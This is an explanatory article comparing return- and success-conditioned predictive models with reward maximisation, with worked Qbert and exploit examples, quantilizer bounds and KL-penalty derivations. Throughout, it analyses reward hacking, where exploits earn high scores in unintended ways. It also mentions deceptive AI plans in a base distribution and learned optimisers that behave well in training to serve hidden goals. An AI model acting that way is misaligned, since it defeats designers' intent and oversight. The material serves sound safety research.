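# Conditioning a predictive model on high-performance demonstrations instead of training it on reward

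## The proposal and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to make a machine good at a task that has a score. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to increase that reward. To condition a predictive model instead, developers first train it to predict how people of all abilities perform the task, given how well each of them did. They then specify a good result, and the model predicts the actions that go with it. Some AI safety researchers prefer this method because the behaviour should stay close to what people have done, whereas a system trained to maximise a score may raise it in ways nobody intended.

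A video game makes the difference easier to see. In Qbert, an arcade game from the early 1980s, the player hops a small creature around a pyramid of cubes, earning points for each cube that changes colour and losing lives to enemies and to falls off the edge. People have recorded plenty of such play: *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017) holds 2,367 human games of five Atari titles, Qbert among them, about 45 hours in all. Imagine a tidier archive of 1,000 Qbert games. Six hundred ended near 2,000 points, 300 near 6,000, 95 near 12,000 and five near 20,000. Suppose also that the five top scorers got there through a bug that hands out points for nothing, and hardly bothered with the pyramids. (The numbers are invented. The bug has a real counterpart: the Atari version of Qbert contains a trick that yields unlimited points.)

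Each recording is a *demonstration*, however well the player did. It contains the screens, the player's moves and the result. The points from a move are its reward, and the total over one game is the *return*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "from the top of the pyramid, hop down-left 60% of the time and down-right 40%". The *base distribution* is the spread of behaviour across the whole archive, before any selection for good results. Here it is mostly weak play.

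*Behaviour cloning* trains a model to copy the recorded moves without using the scores. The clone plays like a player drawn at random from the archive, so about six times in ten it finishes near 2,000. *Reward maximisation*, the aim of standard reinforcement learning, changes the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average total over many games. The program plays, training makes the moves that led to more points than usual more likely, and the cycle repeats. The update does not depend on where the points came from. If the program finds the bug, training will strengthen the moves that exploit it more than any others, because they earn the most points. This is called *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

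The proposal takes its training method from cloning and its interest in scores from reinforcement learning.

### From recordings to actions

The best-known version comes from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of items, or tokens, and assigns probabilities to what comes next. A *decision transformer* does this with a recorded attempt laid out in the following order:

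(R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …, Rₙ, sₙ, aₙ)

Here s is the situation (in Qbert, the screen), a is the action, and R is the return still to come, meaning the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end of the attempt. Chen and colleagues used the return still to come, and not the reward just received, because the actions have to depend on a score that someone wants in the future. One of the 12,000-point games might begin like this:

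| Step | Return still to come (R) | Situation (s) | Action (a) | Points the move earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | top of the pyramid | hop down-left | 25 |
| 2 | 11,975 | second row | hop down-right | 25 |
| 3 | 11,950 | third row | hop up-left, onto a cube that has already changed | 0 |
| 4 | 11,950 | second row | hop down-left | 25 |

Because the game is over, a program can compute the numbers in the second column by working backwards from the final score. The last column only shows the subtraction and is not part of the sequence.

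Training is then ordinary prediction. The network reads the sequence up to a given screen and has to assign a high probability to the move the player made. The data includes all 1,000 games, even the 600 poor ones. The network does learn bad play from these, but it learns to associate that play with a low score. This is the central observation of *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), which points out that a mediocre attempt, though a bad example of how to maximise the reward, is a perfectly good example of how to get the reward it got. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), which describes a single network trained on 41 Atari games, gives two further reasons for keeping the failures. Weak play is more varied than strong play, so it can teach a network more about the game and the consequences of poor decisions. Quality also comes in degrees,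 so it is hard to draw one line between good and bad attempts.

To use the trained model, a person writes a target score, say 12,000, in the first slot and supplies the opening screen. The network gives a probability for each move, and the program samples a move from these probabilities and plays it. If the move earns 25 points, the program writes 11,975 in the next return slot, adds the new screen, and repeats the process until the game ends. The network's input covers only a recent stretch of play, which was 30 steps, or 90 tokens, in most of the Atari tests by Chen and colleagues. The weights stay fixed during play, and the same network will play like a 2,000-point player if the target is 2,000.

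In symbols, an accurate model produces the policy

P(action | situation, return = target),

the probability of each action among those demonstrations that passed through this situation and went on to earn the target. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the method in this way under a name now common in the field, "return-conditioned supervised learning". Take the first hop in Qbert, where only two moves exist. If 80 of the 95 players who finished near 12,000 went left, a perfect model with a target of 12,000 goes left 84% of the time, whatever the other 905 players did. The stated result need not be a score. It can be a correct answer or a completed errand, and the general method is then *success conditioning*, which Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, describes as learning to "act as you would have, given that you eventually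 succeed". *Return conditioning* is the special case in which success means reaching a target return.

The condition applies to the recorded score, which is only a sign of good play. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about large language models, where a prompt plays the role of the target return. A user can condition on observations, but never directly on the facts behind them. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a title announcing a full solution to the problem of AI alignment, and the text it generated began by denying that any single solution exists. When they added the name of a research organisation to the title, the model generated a report that claimed to present the full solution. Neither text contained a solution, and the second prompt had selected for documents that claim to present one.

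### Three ways to ask for a good result

"A good result" can mean several things, and which meaning is chosen matters a lot for safety. Advocates of the method distinguish three ways of asking for a good result.

The simplest option is a fixed target, as in the example above. A person has to choose the number, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) notes, and must know the game well enough to choose sensibly. Keeping the target at 12,000 produces something close to a satisficer, an agent that aims for a good enough score and no higher.

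The next option is to choose by rank, for example by asking for play from the top tenth of recorded returns. Nobody needs to know what counts as a good score in Qbert, because the threshold comes from the recorded games. A *quantilizer* is an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score, and conditioning on a top percentile is a way to build one.

The third way sets no cut-off. It favours every return in proportion to how often the return occurs, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the return. Lee and colleagues did this so that nobody would have to pick a target for each of their games. They put the return after the screen in the sequence, so that the network could itself predict which returns were likely from the current position. At every step their program drew a return R with probability proportional to

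P(R) × exp(κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)),

with κ set to 10, and then drew an action to match. R_low and R_high are the bottom and top of the range of returns. The multiplier at the top of the range is e¹⁰ times the multiplier at the bottom, or about 22,000 times.

Applied once at the start of a game to the imaginary archive, with a range from 0 to 20,000, the three ways draw on the recordings in these proportions:

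| Recorded return | Share of archive | Fixed target of 12,000 | Top tenth | Exponential weight, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 12,000 | 9.5% | 100% | 95% | 24.5% |
| 20,000 (the bug) | 0.5% | 0% | 5% | 70.5% |

Five games in a thousand make up 5% of the behaviour under the percentile rule and about 70% under the exponential rule. The fixed target looks safest only because of the score chosen, and a user who set it at 20,000 would get the bug every time. Under the percentile rule, conditioning on the top tenth can make no behaviour more than ten times as common as it was in the archive, whatever the scores are. The exponential rule has no such fixed limit, and some advocates of conditioning distrust it for that reason. It is also mathematically equivalent to maximising reward with a penalty for departing from the base distribution,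 so it is much closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than the other two rules are.

### Copying experts, copying successes, and conditioning

People often confuse this method with two simpler ones. The older one copies only experts. A developer picks players with a reputation for skill and clones everything they did, including their bad games. Kumar and colleagues point out that this requires near-optimal demonstrations to exist already.

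The other is to copy only successful attempts. The developer trains the model to imitate every Qbert game that scored above 10,000 points, whoever played it, which includes a novice's one good game but not an expert's bad ones. Chen and colleagues call a version of this "percentile behavior cloning". Language model developers also use this method, which they call rejection sampling fine-tuning. They sample many answers from a model, discard the poor ones and continue training on the best. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, list this among the current uses of success conditioning, along with training robots on their own successful practice sessions.

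Conditioning keeps all 1,000 games and leaves the selection until the model is in use. With unlimited data and a perfect predictor, this would make no difference to the result. Filtering at 10,000 points and conditioning on "more than 10,000 points" would both give the moves that players made in the 100 games above that score, which is why Russo can treat filtered fine-tuning and decision transformers as one technique. With a real archive, the results differ because the filtered model has to learn everything, including how the enemies move, from 100 games, while the conditioned model learns how they move from all 1,000. How much this helps depends on how plentiful the good games are. The conditioned model is also adjustable. If a target of 20,000 produces undesirable behavior, the user can lower the target without retraining.

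For reward hacking, the larger difference is between experts and the other two. A person choosing whom to copy can leave out the players who exploit the bug, but any filter based only on scores that lets the best honest games through will also let the five bug games through.

### Where the idea came from

The people who invented return conditioning were not thinking about safety. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed to stop predicting rewards and to feed them in as commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". His system treats every stretch of its own past as a correct execution of the command to earn the reward it earned in the time it took. Since any pair of moments defines a stretch, a trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million training examples. He also described a "more than this" command, which the system learns by pairing its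 actions with only a half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward they brought. The later percentile rule is similar. Kumar and colleagues arrived at a closely related algorithm at the same time, and they complained that standard reinforcement learning is brittle and hard to tune.

Chen and colleagues had a different motive when they introduced the decision transformer in 2021. They wanted to find out whether the methods that had worked well for language could replace the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. They used a fixed set of recordings, whereas the agents of Schmidhuber and of Kumar and colleagues kept collecting their own. The Atari recordings in their tests, and in those of Lee and colleagues, came from a reinforcement learner called DQN during its training. The claim that behaviour will stay close to what people do depends on human demonstrations, which these Atari experiments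 did not use.

The safety case dates from 2022, when researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took up the decision transformer as an alternative to maximising reward. They argued that human recordings carry norms that the reward leaves out. If nobody in the data knocks over a vase on the way to the goal, a model of that data is unlikely to knock one over, even if the reward ignores vases. The same should hold for reward hacking, deception and resistance to being switched off, to the extent that these are rare in the recordings. Learning from recordings also avoids the damage that trial and error can cause. And where people rate a model's answers, aiming for a high rating that human writers regularly earn leaves less room for exploiting the raters' mistakes than aiming for the highest rating possible. Hubinger and colleagues added that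 prediction is a simple objective, which they believe makes it easier to instil than others. They call conditioning the "safest known way" to draw human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models, but they see potentially fatal problems if the model ends up predicting other AI systems, so they would have it predict humans. The 2022 researchers made weaker claims, offering their reasons as suggestive and expecting the plain method to stop at about the level of the best humans. They also conceded that it leaves many worries about learned optimisers unaddressed. A network trained only to predict might still come to search for outputs that serve some objective of its own, and might behave well in training only because that serves the objective later.

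## What conditioning on success computes, compared with maximising reward

It is possible to calculate how far conditioning moves a model away from ordinary human behaviour. The calculation is one application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Here the evidence is that an attempt succeeded, and the probabilities to revise are those of the actions. It needs three quantities:

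- π₀(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrators take action a in situation s.
- Q(s, a) is the success rate of the attempts in which they took action a in situation s and then carried on as usual.
- V(s) is the success rate of all attempts that passed through situation s, which is the average of Q over the actions they took there.

The probability of an action given success equals the probability that the action and success occur together, divided by the probability of success:

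P(a | s, success) = P(a and success | s) / P(success | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

The new probability of an action is therefore its old probability times its success rate divided by the average success rate. Russo builds his analysis on this formula. An action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as common, and an action that always fails disappears. An action that nobody took stays at zero, however well it might have worked. The reward-maximising policy does not depend on π₀. In a task with a single decision, it always takes the action with the highest Q, even if that action is only slightly better than the rest and hardly anyone chose it.

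In a longer task the formula applies at every step. Text generation is the simplest case, because choosing a token fully determines the next situation, which is the text so far plus that token. The success rate after choosing a token, Q, is therefore the V of the next situation. When the factors Q/V are multiplied along a whole successful text, each Q cancels with the V that follows it, leaving 1 divided by the success rate at the start. If 10% of a model's texts succeed, conditioning makes each successful text ten times as common and removes the others. In games with random events the factors don't cancel this way, because conditioning the policy changes its moves but not the odds of those events.

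### Different rules applied to the same attempts

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of the attempts at some task are ordinary and score 50, 9.9% are skilled and score 90, and 0.1% use an exploit that scores 100. Nobody wants the exploit, but the score doesn't reflect that. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the choice among the three kinds of attempt as a single action.

If success means a score of at least 90, every skilled attempt and every exploit succeeds. The average success rate is 10%, so conditioning on success makes both ten times as common, and the exploit goes from 0.1% to 1% of attempts. If success means a score of exactly 100, only the exploit succeeds. The average success rate is then 0.1%, so conditioning raises the exploit from 0.1% to 100% of attempts.

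Under the exponential rule, the result depends on how steeply the weight grows with the score. With a weight of exp(0.1 × score), the exploit's ten extra points make its weight 2.7 times that of a skilled attempt. Skilled attempts are 99 times as common, so the exploit stays rare. With a weight of exp(score), the ratio is about 22,000, and the exploit becomes much more common than skilled attempts.

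Another popular rule is best-of-n sampling, where a model makes n attempts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution that results. The best attempt scores at or below a given value only if all n attempts do. The probability that the best attempt has a particular score is therefore the share of attempts scoring that much or less, raised to the power n, minus the share scoring strictly less, raised to the power n. For the exploit and n = 1,000, the probability is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

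Pure reward maximisation puts all the probability on the exploit, which scores 100. The expected score is an average of 50, 90 and 100, weighted by how often each kind of attempt occurs, so moving any probability from another kind to the exploit raises the expected score.

| Rule | Ordinary (50) | Skilled (90) | Exploit (100) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 54.0 |
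| Score of at least 90 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 90.1 |
| Score of exactly 100 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Weight exp(0.1 × score) | 13.9% | 83.8% | 2.3% | 84.7 |
| Weight exp(score) | about 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | just under 100 |
| Best of 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 76.2 |
| Best of 1,000 | about 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 96.3 |
| Pure maximisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 |

As in Qbert, the safety of conditioning depends on the score chosen. Here, conditioning on "exactly 100" instead of "at least 90" changes the exploit's share by a factor of 100. Although the gentler exponential rule describes the target of a common kind of reinforcement learning, it gives the exploit a 2.3% share, close to the 1% under the "at least 90" threshold.

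### Why a penalty for straying gives the exponential rule

Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually subtract something from the reward when the model moves away from its original behaviour. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ π₀) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / π₀(x) )

Here π₀ is the original model, q is the new one, the sum runs over every possible output x, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Training then aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

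J(q) = (average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible q is the exponential rule. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Write r(x) for the reward of output x, and let

p(x) = π₀(x) × exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting p into the definition of the divergence gives

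KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ π₀) − (average reward under q)/β + log Z = log Z − J(q)/β,

and rearranging gives

J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p).

Because β log Z does not depend on q, J is largest when KL(q ‖ p) is zero, which happens only when q equals p. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates this result for an agent's whole sequence of states and notes that it is mathematically the same as the argument behind variational inference, a standard statistical technique for approximating a distribution that is too hard to compute.

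The example confirms the result. A weight of exp(0.1 × score) corresponds to β = 10:

| Policy | Average score | KL divergence from the base | Score minus penalty, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 54.01 | 0 | 54.01 |
| Score of at least 90 | 90.10 | 2.303 | 67.07 |
| Weight exp(0.1 × score) | 84.65 | 1.600 | 68.65 |
| Exploit only | 100 | 6.908 | 30.92 |

The exponential rule scores highest, as the proof shows it must. The threshold rule scores less than two points lower, although it wasn't designed for this objective. With a weaker penalty of β = 1, the exploit-only policy scores 93.1, against 87.8 for the threshold rule. The exploit earns ten points more than a skilled attempt but is 99 times rarer, so it incurs an extra penalty of β × log 99, or about 4.6β. Under the exponential rule, the two are equally common when β is about 2.2, and the exploit is more common when β is lower.

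A conditioned model can reach the same target without reinforcement learning by applying the sampling procedure of Lee and colleagues once to the whole attempt. It draws a return R with probability proportional to P(R) × exp(R/β), then acts conditioned on a return of R. Multiplying the probability of drawing R by the probability of the attempt given R gives p(x) again.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalised objective itself as a form of conditioning. For example, a judge might accept each attempt at random with probability exp((score − 100)/10). The judge would then accept 0.7% of ordinary attempts, 37% of skilled ones and every exploit, which comes to 4.3% of all attempts. By Bayes' rule, the exploit's share of the accepted attempts is 0.1% × 100/4.3, or 2.3%, as in the table. In this interpretation, the original model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how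 much the evidence counts. Hubinger and colleagues rely on the same result when they discuss language models trained on human ratings. They write that the model updates modestly under a strong penalty, while a very weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as absolute truth.

Dymetman shows that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the target of penalised training approaches the original model conditioned on success as β shrinks to zero. Of all the policies that always succeed, that conditioned model is also the closest to the original in KL divergence. If success means a score of at least 90, the target succeeds 23% of the time at β = 1 and 99.96% of the time at β = 0.1. The ratio of skilled attempts to exploits stays at 99 to 1 for every value of β, because both earn the same reward.

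The proof concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly. Conditioning and penalised reinforcement learning can share a target and still fail differently, because a conditioned model learns to predict recordings, while reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The explicit penalty may also matter less in practice than it appears to in the algebra. Hubinger and colleagues report that it often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a chosen distance from its starting point.

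### What success conditioning optimises

Success conditioning never estimates which action is best, and for several years nobody knew what optimisation problem it solved, if any. According to Russo, it exactly solves a trust-region problem, in which the goal is to improve a policy as much as possible without moving it more than a set distance from the old one. TRPO and PPO, two of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, are based on the same idea. In those algorithms, the developer chooses the distance and usually measures it by KL divergence.

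Success conditioning differs on both counts. It measures distance by the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ ( π(a) − π₀(a) )² / π₀(a)

Dividing by π₀(a) means that adding probability to an action the demonstrators rarely took uses up more of the limit. The data determines the size of the limit through a quantity that Russo names *action-influence*. In each situation, it is the standard deviation of Q across the demonstrators' actions, divided by V and then squared. Action-influence is high when success depends heavily on which action a demonstrator took. It is zero when every action works equally well, or when the demonstrators always take the same action.

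By the theorem, the success-conditioned policy has the largest improvement of all policies whose average chi-squared distance from the demonstrators is no more than the average action-influence. Both averages are taken over the situations that occur in successful attempts. Improvement here means the average of Q − V for the new policy's actions, taken over the situations that the old policy visits. It approximates the real gain well when the two policies are close.

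For each action, the proof uses the relative change in its probability, π/π₀ − 1, and its relative advantage, Q/V − 1. Up to a constant, the improvement is the average product of these two numbers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large this average can be for a policy at a given distance from π₀, and a policy reaches the limit when the two numbers are proportional. Conditioning reaches the limit because Bayes' rule makes the two numbers equal.

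The same equality gives a second result. In every situation, the following three quantities are identical under exact success conditioning:

1. the improvement relative to the old success rate;
2. the chi-squared distance between the new policy and the old one;
3. the action-influence.

In the example, success means a score of at least 90. Conditioning on success raises the success rate from 10% to 100%, a relative gain of 9. The chi-squared distance is also 9, the sum of 0.9 for ordinary attempts, 8.019 for skilled ones and 0.081 for the exploit. The standard deviation of Q is 0.3, and dividing it by the original success rate of 0.1 and squaring the result also gives 9.

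Exact success conditioning can never lower the success rate, because the relative gain from any situation is at least the action-influence, which cannot be negative. But the policy may barely change. Russo illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. One arm pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the old policy pulls each half the time. By Bayes' rule, the new policy pulls the worse arm with probability 0.495 and the better arm with probability 0.505. Its success rate is 0.50005, up from 0.5. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap between the old policy and the best one. Action-influence here is only 0.0001.

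A reinforcement learner with enough data would find the better arm and stay with it. Russo points out, however, that when conditioning barely improves the policy, anyone with access to both models can detect this without running the new one. They can compute the chi-squared distance between the two models from the successful attempts already recorded, and if the distance is tiny, so is the improvement. An ordinary reinforcement learner may fail by changing its policy a lot for the worse, and its developers may not find out until they run it.

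Russo's description of success conditioning as conservative is fair for a fixed definition of success, but the limit loosens as the definition gets stricter. In the example, conditioning on exactly 100 gives an action-influence of 999, and the resulting policy always chooses the exploit while staying within the limit. The theorem also concerns success as recorded in the data, so the exploit counts as an improvement.

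A user can keep all the information in a score, not just whether it passes a threshold, by returning to the imaginary judge. Russo's version accepts an attempt with probability equal to its score as a fraction of the maximum. The success rate is then the average score as a fraction of the maximum, so raising one raises the other. This is safe but very slow. In the example, it raises the exploit only from 0.1% to 0.19%, and the average score only from 54.0 to 56.7. The threshold of 90 raises the average to 90.1, a gain more than 13 times as large. Russo gives an exact formula for the difference. The gain grows with the square root of the action-influence, which is why a sharp threshold speeds up improvement, and shrinks if the actions that do well by the threshold are not the ones that do well by the score. A threshold set too high can therefore lower the average score by favouring actions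 that reach it only occasionally, by luck.

### Rare actions

Exploits are usually rare in human data, so it matters a great deal how each kind of limit treats rare actions. Suppose a policy may move a distance of 1 from the demonstrators and spends all of it on a single action. The largest share it can give that action is as follows:

| Share of the action in the base | Largest share with KL divergence up to 1 | Largest share with chi-squared up to 1 |
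|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |

A distance of 1 means different things in the two measures, so the columns are best compared by how fast they fall. From the second row to the third, the action becomes a thousand times rarer. The KL column falls by a little more than half, while the chi-squared column falls to about a thirtieth of its value. Russo proves that, in general, the largest share for an action of small probability δ is proportional to √δ under a chi-squared limit and to 1/log(1/δ) under a KL limit. This is because raising the action to a share p produces a chi-squared divergence of roughly p²/δ, but a KL divergence of only about p × log(p/δ).

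A weakness of KL penalties is that logarithms grow very slowly. Turning a one-in-a-million action into the only action produces a KL divergence of about 14, so penalised reinforcement learning favours the change if that action earns over 14β more reward than everything else. The chi-squared divergence for the same change is nearly a million. Even so, a chi-squared limit doesn't protect against a user who sets a one-in-a-million condition, because the limit then rises to match. The harm a rare action can do under each rule has to be calculated separately.

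The two measures also treat dropped behaviour differently. TRPO uses KL(π₀ ‖ π), the KL divergence with the old policy first, which is infinite if the new policy never does something the old one did. Under the threshold of 90, conditioning drops ordinary attempts altogether, which makes this KL divergence infinite but adds only 0.9 to the chi-squared divergence. Success conditioning can therefore drop common behaviour while keeping the chi-squared divergence small, provided it moves to other behaviour that was already reasonably common.

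### Variety among good answers

Conditioning on success preserves the relative frequencies of different successful strategies. Suppose the 9.9% in the example consists of 6.6% cautious play and 3.3% bold play, both scoring 90. Conditioning on a score of at least 90 multiplies each share by ten, so cautious play remains twice as common as bold play. If the exploit is removed, so that 90 is the highest score, a reward maximiser gets 90 from all-cautious play, all-bold play or any mixture of the two, and its objective doesn't favour any of them. Dymetman shows that the same is true whenever several answers are correct: infinitely many policies are optimal, including one that always gives the same answer.

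If one output scores even slightly higher than the others, the maximiser should produce only that output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it is separate from reward hacking, because it would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly and the search for good outputs were also perfect. A storytelling model that always told the single best story would be of little use. They cite experiments in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied.

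Some advocates consider variety the best reason to prefer conditioning for language models. Someone who wants several drafts to choose from, or a list of suggested completions, needs a range of good answers, not just the top one. The advantage is smaller for an agent that acts in the world, which may need only one good plan. Even for tasks with a single best output, Korbak and colleagues see some value in keeping the whole distribution, because it shows how uncertain the model is.

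Recent training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, shows a similar loss. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a central paradox of the method that the model solves more problems on one attempt but often fewer when it has many attempts at each. Dymetman notes that with many attempts the trained model sometimes does worse than the original, which suggests that training has concentrated probability on a few solutions the model already had.

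In theory, a KL penalty should prevent this loss of variety, because its target keeps the original model's proportions among equally good answers. But *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that while variety keeps declining without a penalty, adding one preserves only some of it and lowers accuracy on the training problems. The penalty helps only if the original model was already fairly good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself creates the pressure to collapse. The penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, so developers have to tune it carefully.

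Dymetman offers an explanation for why the penalty can fail even though its target is right. A real network usually cannot match the target exactly, so training can only find the best of the imperfect policies available to it. He gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One imperfect policy is right 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost exactly as the conditioned model would. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.06, the penalised objective ranks the repetitive policy higher, because the five-point gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for lost variety.

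Supervised training on successful attempts avoids this trap because it minimises KL(p ‖ q) rather than KL(q ‖ p), where p is the conditioned model and q is the network. KL(p ‖ q) is large whenever the network gives too little probability to a successful answer that is common in the data, so a network that ignores half of the good answers has a high loss. Korbak and colleagues mention a fine-tuning method that minimises the same divergence, isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, and gives results comparable to those of penalised training. They conclude that penalised reinforcement learning succeeds because it matches distributions, not because it maximises reward.

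Conditioning preserves whatever variety the base distribution has among its good answers, but it adds none. If 95% of the correct solutions in the data use the same method, 95% of the conditioned model's solutions will too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a related criticism of penalised training. It finds that when the penalty is weak and rewards are equal, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated.

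Varied behaviour is also not necessarily close to human behaviour. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes preventing collapse by dividing each outcome's reward by the probability of that outcome, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. If each of the three kinds of attempt in the example counts as one outcome, the policy produces them in the ratio 50:90:100. This is far more varied than pure maximisation would give, but 42% of the attempts are the exploit.

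## What staying close to human behaviour guarantees when the score is flawed

A score is a proxy for what people want, such as points for good play in Qbert or a rating for a helpful answer. A proxy tends to stop working once someone aims for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Conditioning does not fix the proxy. The argument for its safety is that selecting among things people already do limits how much worse the results can get, and there is a proven bound for selection by rank.

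Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilizers as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved this guarantee. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives two examples. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% of a base distribution has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for the top 1% the limit is 100 times.

The proof takes two lines. Let P(x) be the probability of an attempt x in the base distribution, and let E be the event that the attempt lands in the top fraction q. An attempt cannot both occur and land in the top fraction more often than it occurs, so

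P(x | E) = P(x and E) / P(E) ≤ P(x) / q.

Now let h(x) be the harm an attempt does, which is zero or more. Multiplying by h(x) and adding up over all attempts gives

Σ P(x | E) h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) h(x).

The limit holds for any score, however badly chosen, because the argument doesn't depend on the score. In the earlier example, 0.1% of human attempts used an exploit. With q = 0.1, that share can rise to at most 1%, and it reaches 1% because attempts that use the exploit always score in the top tenth. If each exploit costs $1 million to put right, the human attempts cost $1,000 each on average, and the quantilizer's attempts cost at most $10,000 each on average. A reward maximiser that finds the exploit costs $1 million on every attempt.

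Taylor also showed that no other rule achieves a higher expected score with the same guarantee against hidden harm, and *When to use quantilization* restates her argument. If no action may become more than ten times as common as it was among the demonstrators, the highest expected score comes from making the top-scoring tenth of actions ten times as common and dropping the rest, which is quantilizing. A strategy that exceeds this limit for some action has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action.

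Quantilizing also answers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would certainly reach the satisficer's target score. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is unlikely to build one if people in the base distribution hardly ever do.

### Choosing once and choosing at every step

The limit of 1/q applies to one selection. If a program selects the top fraction q at each of T steps, the factors multiply, and a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as common.

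Suppose the exploit takes three moves in a row, and the demonstrators make each of them one time in ten, so they complete the exploit in 0.1% of attempts. A program that ranks whole attempts and picks from the top tenth uses the exploit at most 1% of the time. If a program instead ranks the available moves at each step by the score they can lead to, the exploit's next move may make up the entire top tenth all three times, and the program then uses the exploit in every attempt. To limit the total increase in probability to a factor of 10 over 100 steps, a program could discard no more than the lowest-ranked 2.3% of behaviour at each step.

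A language model conditioned on success also chooses one token at a time, but it avoids the problem because its step-by-step factors multiply to exactly 1 divided by the success rate, as the last section showed. In a game with random events, they can multiply to more than that. A player who has had bad luck and still aims for 12,000 points imitates the few games in which demonstrators recovered from a similar position, so whatever they did in those games becomes much more common.

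MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but only by assuming the costs are independent.

### What the bound takes for granted

The bound compares the selected behaviour with the base distribution, so it gives little protection if the base distribution is dangerous. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model prompted with a description of a good and capable person trying to complete a task. The model might produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good. A program that draws many plans and keeps the best may select one from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist, because the base distribution gives such plans a small probability.

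The same essay argues that quantilizing gains little. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples provides only about 10 bits of selection, takes 1,000 times as much computing as one sample, and allows 1,000 times the harm. It concludes that quantilizing increases a model's danger about as much as its power. A commenter replied that, for tasks that don't need much selection, the right comparison is with systems that have no human base distribution. That seems fair, but it narrows the claim considerably.

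The bound also assumes that unmeasured effects can be harmful but not beneficial. Suppose half the attempts at a task do unmeasured good worth 1,000 and the other half do unmeasured harm of 1,000. The average harm is zero, so a bound set at any multiple of the average is also zero, yet the top half by score might consist entirely of the harmful attempts. *When to use quantilization* argues that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation carries a guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, maximising may be better. Quantilizing is best between these cases, when an action can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. The essay leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets this condition.

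Finally, the base distribution in the proof is the one the program samples from, which is a trained model's estimate of human behaviour. Suppose people do something terrible once in a million attempts, but the model, trained on too few cases, estimates the rate at one in 1,000. Conditioning on the top tenth can raise that rate tenfold to 1%, which is within the bound for the model but 10,000 times the human rate.

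### Errors with heavy tails

The bound limits the harm selection can do but does not determine how much selection helps, which depends on how often the score is badly wrong. The score can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an attempt and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Stock returns are heavy-tailed in this sense, unlike human heights.

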